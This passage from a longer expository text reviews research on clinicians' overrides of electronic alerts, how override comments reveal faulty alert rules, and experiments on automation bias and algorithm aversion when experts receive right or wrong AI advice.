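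Doctors could also type a reason, but they did so for only 13,461 overrides, or 0.3%. Of those entries, 68% were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Yet when two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides against patients' records, they judged 79% appropriate. The sample heavily overrepresented rare kinds of alert, so 79% isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million overrides. The review does suggest that doctors' decisions can be mostly reasonable even when their recorded reasons are useless.

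Across ten US sites, Wright and colleagues found 177 coded reasons for overriding drug interaction alerts. Each site offered between 3 and 100. They classed 89 of the 177 as irrelevant to drug interactions, including "Patient is NOT Pregnant" and "Barrett's Esophagus" (a condition of the gullet). Many sites used the same menu for every kind of drug alert. Doctors chose irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. The true share of inaccurate reasons is probably higher, because a doctor who clicks at random will often pick a plausible one.

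Overall, doctors gave a reason for 71% of overrides, but two sites that required a reason account for most of that figure. At the other eight, the combined rate was 37%, and individual sites ranged from 8% to 82%. The sites with the lowest and highest of these rates both offered three reasons to choose from, so a short menu is not enough to get doctors to answer.

Differences between menus also make it risky to compare reasons across hospitals. "Will monitor or take precautions" was the most common category overall, yet only five of the ten sites offered it. At the other five, a doctor who planned to monitor the patient had to choose something else or leave the reason blank.

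### Overrides that were not rejections

An override record can make it look as if a doctor rejected a warning when the doctor agreed with it. Suppose a patient takes drug A, and the doctor wants to replace it with drug B, which interacts with it. At some of the sites in Wright and colleagues' study, the doctor could not stop drug A from the alert window, so they had to override the alert, finish ordering drug B and then remember to cancel drug A. Doctors at the ten sites gave reasons of this kind, such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug", 11,969 times.

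A randomised trial shows that override records can understate an alert's influence. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed an alert that recommended treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared 1,243 times at 15 clinics, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time. But doctors who saw the alert ordered what it recommended more often than doctors in the control group (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert and placed the order later by another route.

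Records of acceptances were no more reliable. When doctors accepted a recommendation to start one of the two main types of drug, the order went into a basket for signature, and they signed only 33% to 39% of those orders. In four cases a doctor appears to have signed an order by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

The trial's menu also influenced which reasons doctors gave. Apart from "other", it offered only promises, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will discuss with patient", and these accounted for 89% of overrides. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before seeing the patient. One doctor typed, "Never met him yet". Postponing the decision was reasonable in that situation, but it means the records provide little information about why doctors eventually did or didn't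 prescribe the drug.

### Using annoyed comments to find broken rules

Typed comments have proved much more useful for checking the alerts themselves. A student at Partners HealthCare in Boston noticed that some override comments sounded strongly frustrated, and colleagues found that several of the alerts that prompted them were faulty. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then tested whether a hospital could find faults this way systematically.

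The study covered reminders and warnings, such as those for overdue blood tests, but not drug-interaction alerts. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those rules drew ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to that logic. It counted as improvable if the logic worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. A second reviewer checked each verdict.

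The researchers found 62 broken rules and 13 improvable ones. That makes 75 malfunctioning rules, or 26.6% of all 282. Three examples show how the comments pointed to the fault:

- **Potassium.** An alert for patients on the heart drug digoxin warned of low or missing potassium results, and doctors objected that the patient had a normal result. The rule was misfiring when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, the alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474.
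- **Beta blockers.** An alert recommended a beta blocker for patients with heart disease who were already on one called carvedilol. The drug database filed carvedilol under a separate class that the rule didn't include. One of the comments was "you are stupid".
- **Cyclosporine.** An alert asked for blood tests for patients taking this immune-suppressing drug. It also appeared for patients who used cyclosporine eye drops and did not need the tests.

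The 26.6% figure could be too low, because the researchers did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But they counted a rule as broken if it misfired even once, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the rules were usually wrong.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the team also tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. Each gave every rule a score between 0 and 1:

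1. **Comment frequency** is the share of a rule's alerts that drew any comment.
2. **The cranky-comment score** is the share of a rule's comments containing words, phrases or punctuation from a hand-made list of signs of annoyance. The researchers started with likely terms, searched for comments that used them, and added other telling terms from those comments. They dropped terms that brought up too many irrelevant comments.
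3. **The classifier score** is the share of a rule's comments that a Naive Bayes classifier flagged as worth investigating. A person first labelled ten comments for each rule. From these the program learned which words and word pairs were typical of comments worth investigating, and it combined them as if each were independent evidence.

| Ranking method | Malfunctioning rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
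|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky comments | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order (expected) | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Comment frequency was useless for identifying malfunctioning rules, probably because doctors often comment to explain something about the patient rather than to complain. The content of the comments was a much better guide. The classifier barely beat the word list, although labelling its training comments took much more work.

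I expect the word list to do somewhat worse elsewhere, since the researchers appear to have built it from the same comments they tested it on. Aaron and colleagues note that both successful methods predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and faults only indirectly. The hospital decided its staff could read every comment, which averaged only 25 characters, and began sending them a daily email with the cranky ones highlighted.

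### Why complaints are better evidence than justifications

It may seem odd that the same kind of record can be so poor at showing whether a decision was sound and so good at exposing faulty rules. One reason is that complaints about a rule accumulate. Suppose 20% of the comments on a faulty rule complain of a misfire, compared with 5% of the comments on a sound one. A single complaint then multiplies the odds that the rule is faulty by four. If 10 out of 50 comments complain, the odds rise by a factor of

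$$\left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right)^{40} \approx 1{,}000.$$

This assumes that the comments are independent. Ten complaints from one irritated doctor would be little more evidence than a single complaint, so a hospital should count the people complaining as well as the comments.

A doctor's stated reason for an override has to be checked against the patient's chart, no matter how many other doctors give the same reason. If a thousand doctors say they will monitor their patients, that doesn't show that a particular doctor ordered a particular test. Once someone has checked the chart, the stated reason adds little evidence.

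A complaint can also be useful without being reliable, because the hospital can test it against the rule. A mistaken complaint takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas an auditor who accepts a false justification records a bad decision as a good one. One complaint may therefore be enough to start a repair, although many are better evidence that a repair is needed.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the past 24 hours. One user overrode it and wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The patient had received carvedilol, which was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After staff added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

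### Reading comments every day

That repair came from a programme at two large health systems, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Rubins and colleagues report 623,270 override comments over 30 months, although their dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Doctors and nurses commented on 1.8% of alerts in Boston and 0.9% in Nashville. Staff read the previous day's comments each working day and often checked the patient's chart to see what had happened.

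Both systems also put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on each alert. Clicking a face opened a feedback form that went straight to the team. The forms drew only 2,639 written comments, but they reached the team faster than override comments did. A warning about a type of antidepressant that can be dangerous under anaesthesia once began to appear for every adult patient, because someone had loosened the rule to take a screenshot and the change had gone live by accident. Complaints arrived within minutes of clinics opening, while override comments would not have reached the team until the following day. The team fixed the rule within four hours, after the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It has since appeared in about 1.5 encounters a day.

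Users also typed things into the comment box that its designers never expected. Some entered their passwords, so the team had to build a filter to remove them. Others responded to an alert about MRI scans and metal implants with messages such as "please discuss with patient", apparently assuming that the scanning staff would see them, but the scanning department never received them. A hospital that invites comments therefore has to make clear who will read them, or the box becomes a safety risk.

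In Boston, the team spent about an hour each working day reading comments and up to half an hour more on charts. They read each comment for roughly eight seconds on average, which is long enough to spot a complaint but not to investigate it. Rubins and colleagues describe four repairs as examples but do not say how many faults the programme found in total, so it's hard to judge whether the work was worth the time it took. They also excluded drug-interaction alerts.

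### Summaries by language models

Language models can reduce the number of override comments that people have to read. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 group the reasons for rejecting each of eight alerts at Vanderbilt, using 3,919 comments on the alerts. Two physicians also summarised the comments, and five experts rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and the same for accuracy (4.5), and the experts found no invented content in them. The researchers also claim that GPT-4's summaries were more useful, but the difference was small (4.0 against 3.9) and missed the study's own threshold for statistical significance. They estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17.

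The physicians made mistakes that GPT-4 avoided. Some comments on an alert about preventing blood clots described the patient as "ambulatory", meaning able to walk. One physician left this out, and the other thought it referred to an outpatient clinic.

However, a good summary of common reasons may be of little help in finding faults. GPT-4 produced categories such as "specific medical circumstances", which are accurate but too vague for a repair team to act on. One of the human summaries noted that an alert had recommended the wrong time for a blood test, the kind of detail that leads to a repair. A single comment revealed the carvedilol fault, and a summary of the main themes could easily have omitted that comment. Liu and colleagues suggest having the model also flag individual comments for human review. They did not test whether any summary led to a better alert.

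Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, studied an alert at Stanford Hospital that used a predictive score to identify patients who might be getting worse. Staff had typed 778 comments on why the patient was deteriorating or what they planned to do, and 153 of them were uninformative. ChatGPT sorted the usable comments into categories in substantial agreement with a human coder (kappa 0.76 for causes and 0.78 for actions). This probably overstates how well it would do on new comments, because the final test included the fifth of the data on which the researchers had already discussed its disagreements with the coder. Even perfect sorting would not show whether a doctor who wrote "continue to monitor" did so.

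### Screening alerts by their override counts

A hospital can also look for faulty alerts without using comments. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023, excluding drug-interaction and allergy alerts. They ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted how each count changed over time. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The counts were steady for eight of these and rose sharply for the other three. The team showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff, and interviewed users about one alert that the panel couldn't explain.

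The paper calls the eight steady alerts the "most malfunctioning", but the panel's comments don't really support that label. The panel attributed four of the eight, such as reminders to complete paperwork on blood transfusions, to regulatory requirements. Staff may find such alerts useless even when they work as intended.

The alert that puzzled the panel warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides of it jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. The override counts helped the researchers locate the problem, but they learned the cause only by interviewing nurses. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and bedside nurses, many of them new, thought that checking isolation precautions was the infection-control team's job. The researchers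 recommended showing the alert only to that team, without interrupting anyone.

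## Automation bias: experiments in which experts are given wrong AI advice

Researchers can test how well experts catch an AI system's errors by deliberately giving the experts wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with sound advice measures how much an AI error worsens their decisions. Comparing it with no advice shows whether the experts would have done better alone. Comparing it with the same wrong advice from a person shows whether the effect depends on the advice coming from an AI.

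### From the flight simulator to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had participants fly a simulation, some with a computer that tracked the system's state and advised them what to do, and others without it. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers rather than pilots.

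A comparison in *Automation* used the same events with and without a decision aid. People with the aid missed problems that it failed to report, and the comparison suggests that the aid, rather than general complacency, caused this. On the other events, the aid modestly improved their performance.

An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission is following a machine's wrong recommendation. The Shanghai doctors who prescribed a doubled dose of nasal spray when the alert software gave no warning may have made errors of omission. The distinction matters for override records because only an error of commission involves a wrong output that someone could have rejected. A high catch rate therefore doesn't protect against missing warnings. The recent experiments with doctors and teachers mostly test errors of commission.

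### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

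Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a score with points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, the top diagnosis and sensible next steps. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

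These averages probably understate how much wrong recommendations reduce performance, because they cover all six cases and only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted shortfall on the cases with errors was about 28 points rather than 14.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also doesn't show that the advice was harmful because it came from a machine. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that wrong information from any source would have lowered the physicians' scores. If they are right, teaching doctors to be suspicious of AI in particular would address only part of the problem.

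### The same wrong mark with two labels

To test this objection, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8; in the lenient version, the student had only one right and deserved a 2. Teachers were shown which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

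The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Goulas and colleagues report this as a 22% increase. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

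Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem mostly right. Teachers were already 1.38 points away from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had suggested the harsh 5, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But a purely general weakness for bad advice would not produce even that difference. It is unclear how much of the 1.38 points came from the suggested mark, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion and teachers may disagree about marking anyway.

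The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a school. Each teacher marked only one exercise, no real student was affected, and the errors were easier to see than most real errors. Greater ambiguity could make teachers rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves.

Goulas and colleagues argue that many teachers deferred to the AI because they took its strictness as a sign of competence. Their evidence comes from questions that the teachers answered after marking, so the answers may partly reflect the marks they had just given. The explanation also fits poorly with the answers, since teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. People can evidently defer to a system that they say they don't trust much, as these teachers were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade students (−1.0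 on a scale from −5 to 5).

The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou calls this pattern counterintuitive and concerning, because one might expect these people to use AI most critically. It would be premature to choose reviewers on this basis, since some of the subgroups' confidence intervals overlap and the researchers advise caution about the differences.

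### Why harsh and lenient errors need separate results

If Goulas and colleagues had averaged the two versions, they would have estimated the effect of the AI label at only about 0.1 points. Readers would probably have concluded that the label hardly mattered, even though it made teachers less likely to correct unfairly low marks.

The result for lenient marks is much less certain than the result for harsh ones. The estimated effect was −0.11 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. So the experiment doesn't show that teachers treat lenient AI and lenient colleagues alike. A combined analysis gives better evidence for an asymmetry, because the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions.

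The direction of an error also affects how much harm it does, so $M$ in the decision rule may be much larger for one kind of error than for the other. An undeserved low mark may keep a student off a course. A missed heart murmur may leave a patient untreated, while a false alarm leads to another test. Reviewers could become better at catching the less harmful errors and worse at catching the more harmful ones without any change in their overall catch rate.

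### Advice that shifts an estimate without replacing it

People can reject an AI's answer and still let it influence them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum required for direct DNA sequencing. Overestimates are usually the more dangerous mistake, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a falsely reassuring test result.

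In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold when the AI was also wrong. This is the study's "automation bias rate" of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The rate differs from the share of wrong advice that experts followed, because the 560 estimates include images for which the AI was right and others for which the expert had been wrong from the start. Among cases where the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong, the rate must have been higher.

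Correct AI advice corrected 29 wrong estimates, fewer than the 38 that wrong advice made wrong. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with AI. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. AI advice can therefore improve estimates overall while putting slightly more of them on the wrong side of the threshold that determines what happens next.

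Some of these changes would probably have happened without the AI advice. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, may by chance give one estimate above 25% and one below. The researchers can't say how often this happens, because no group repeated the task without AI.

They also estimated how strongly the AI's figure pulled the experts' estimates towards it. A simple model treats the final estimate as a weighted average,

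$$F = (1-w)I + wA,$$

where $I$ is the expert's own first estimate, $A$ is the AI's estimate and $w$ is the weight on the AI. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Suppose an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40%, and $w$ is 0.45. The expert's final estimate will be 29%. An override record would show that the expert rejected the AI's figure, but the AI would still have pushed the estimate across the threshold.

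Giving some weight to advice is sensible, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces error. But the experts also moved towards inaccurate AI estimates, though less strongly. They gave the AI more weight under the time pressure of a countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without it). Wrong advice spoiled 19 estimates with the countdown and 19 without it, but the spoiled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on very few cases.

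More experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar pattern in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

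### Physicians who missed a failing system

These experiments show how people respond to individual errors. A hospital also needs to know whether its staff would notice that a system had started to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants received advice from what they believed was an AI that had been 96% accurate in testing. The paper calls all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

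The advice was right for 90% of the first ten heart sounds, then for 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the last block, the picture of each sound came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. By then the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected its wrong advice 58.3% of the time. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored zero. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly. In the last three blocks, people who had seen the advice were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone.

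In the first block, they did worse than the AI, so they must have rejected some sound advice, the mistake studied in research on algorithm aversion. The same group therefore overrode a good system too often and a bad one too rarely.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The participants who answered first also became less confident in their own initial answers, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI when they disagreed with it. Their caution seems right, because no participant saw a lower accuracy figure.

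The system's accuracy in the trial fell from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, and few real systems decline that quickly. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. But doctors in practice might catch more errors because they can see the patient and order another test, which participants could not do. Unlike the mammogram study, the trial detected no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians it could easily have missed one.

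### Training, explanations and warnings

There is little evidence that training protects experts from wrong AI advice. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the harm. Monash Business School reports that the team that ran the teacher experiment is developing a course specifically on AI oversight. Megalokonomou argues that telling people that AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. That is plausible, but the course has no published results yet.

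In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students diagnostic tasks with and without explanations of the AI's advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. But if following a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the AI has to be right more than about 91% of the time for explanations to do more good than harm. Explanations that make people more willing to follow every recommendation are useful with an accurate system, but they don't help people catch its errors.

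Practising doctors may be less vulnerable than lay people or medical students to a persuasive explanation of wrong AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Fluent explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred more to wrong advice than physicians did. The lead researcher, Orson Xu, suggests that an experienced doctor can check an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a novice may treat the explanation as evidence.

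A designer can also try a nudge, which draws attention to a possible problem without making the person do anything, such as a message giving the AI's confidence when that confidence is low. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included such a message in one version of an AI tool, and it made no significant difference compared with an ordinary explanation. They had more success with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can rely on the system.

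### Making people answer first

The 199 participants in that experiment were ordinary people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph.

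Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three kinds of cognitive forcing: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
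| AI shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but about half of the overrides under cognitive forcing replaced the AI's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. People with no AI still did much better on the same questions.

Overall accuracy rose by only one point. A quarter of the questions came with wrong suggestions, so the 19-point gain on those questions would by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. This implies that accuracy on questions with sound suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. The drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if cognitive forcing made people more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

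The designs that reduced overreliance the most also received the worst ratings from users. The benefit also depended partly on the person. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance, although both groups got better at finding the right ingredient.

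Cognitive forcing did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, where all the AI's advice was wrong, participants who had to answer before seeing it got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw it first. The 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so it isn't good evidence that cognitive forcing did harm, but it does make a benefit of more than about two points in that block unlikely. Some participants wrote down the correct answer first and still changed it to match the AI's wrong advice.

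Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In the meal experiment, people could look at the photograph and see an ingredient the AI had overlooked. A heart murmur is harder to verify, and the advice was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal". The heart-sound participants had also been told the AI was 96% accurate, which gave them a reason to abandon their own answer when the AI's differed. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled three designs, only one of which required an initial answer, though they found no significant differences among the three. Cognitive forcing may work best when rechecking the evidence can settle the question, but neither experiment tested that directly.

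The dermatology study offers some support for answering first. Columbia DBMI reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. So the order can matter even for experienced doctors, but the heart-sound trial shows that answering first won't reliably protect them from wrong advice. It also takes time, which may be acceptable for a diagnosis but not for every command a programmer has to approve from a coding agent.

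An initial answer can be valuable even if it doesn't improve the final decision, because it gives the organisation a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. If doctors classify 80% of heart sounds correctly on their own, and their errors are independent of the AI's, each doctor would disagree on average with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 2.6 sounds out of ten, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 4.4. One doctor could easily attribute the extra disagreements to bad luck or a difficult set of recordings. Across 24 doctors judging ten sounds each, the expected number of disagreements would rise from about 62 to 106, which a hospital could notice without knowing who was right in any individual case.

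## Algorithm aversion: experiments and company records of overridden forecasts

Psychologists have studied the rejection of good advice mainly by asking people to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Such rejection also occurred early in the heart-sound trial.

### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how real students had done compared with their classmates. They used eight facts from each student's application, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same facts to predict the same students' performance.

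The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own predictions and using the model's for ten more students, and earned $1 for each chosen prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

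The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the true results (0.53) than the participants' predictions did (0.16), but people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Of the participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

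One explanation is that people simply learned the model was worse than they had thought. The participants' beliefs in the first study partly support this. The table shows how often they thought each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The last row is inferred from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
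|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's results judged the model more realistically than people who had seen nothing, but they chose worse because they remained far too optimistic about themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, since people who had seen both sets of results still rated the model slightly higher on average. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, especially after watching the model err.

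The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, which used the airline task, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who had not watched the model chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

These experiments also differ from ordinary oversight because participants had to choose between themselves and the model before seeing its predictions. In three of the five studies, that one choice covered ten forecasts. Someone who wouldn't hand over ten decisions at once might still accept nine of the ten recommendations if they arrived one at a time.

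### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to predict high school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. Of those who could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could replace ten of the 20 predictions with any number.

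People who could adjust the model's predictions also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model. Those allowed to adjust the predictions by up to ten percentiles moved them by 4.7 percentiles on average. In a later study, people were about equally willing to use the model whether the limit on adjustments was tight or loose.

This suggests that an organisation can get people to use a good model by giving them a small amount of control, even if their adjustments make the forecasts slightly worse. But the participants had no extra information, because the model used the same nine facts about each student that they saw. A cap on adjustments would do much more harm if the forecaster had important information that the model lacked. If the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, a forecaster who knows he has a broken leg but can change the forecast by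 at most ten points can only lower it to 80%.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people often give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment.

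As in the study of pathology experts, the researchers measured the weight that people gave to advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

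People can prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. They should have almost entirely replaced their own guesses with it, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

Expertise made people less open to advice. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 members of the public forecast events such as Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When both groups received the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than the public. Their behaviour looks more like overconfidence than a dislike of algorithms, and resembles that of the baseball experts who neglected a useful rule.

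### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies tested different situations. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, and their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing a model's mistakes, and usually had them choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Before seeing any results, their participants also tended to prefer the model or to have no clear preference.

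Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone the results of earlier forecasts. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but 66% chose it over their own judgement. Overseers who override a system usually rely on their own judgement, so experiments that compare two outside advisers probably understate how often people will reject good advice at work.

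More recent research suggests that both aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them can change. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 survey study, found that people were about equally split between preferring human and algorithmic decision-makers across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

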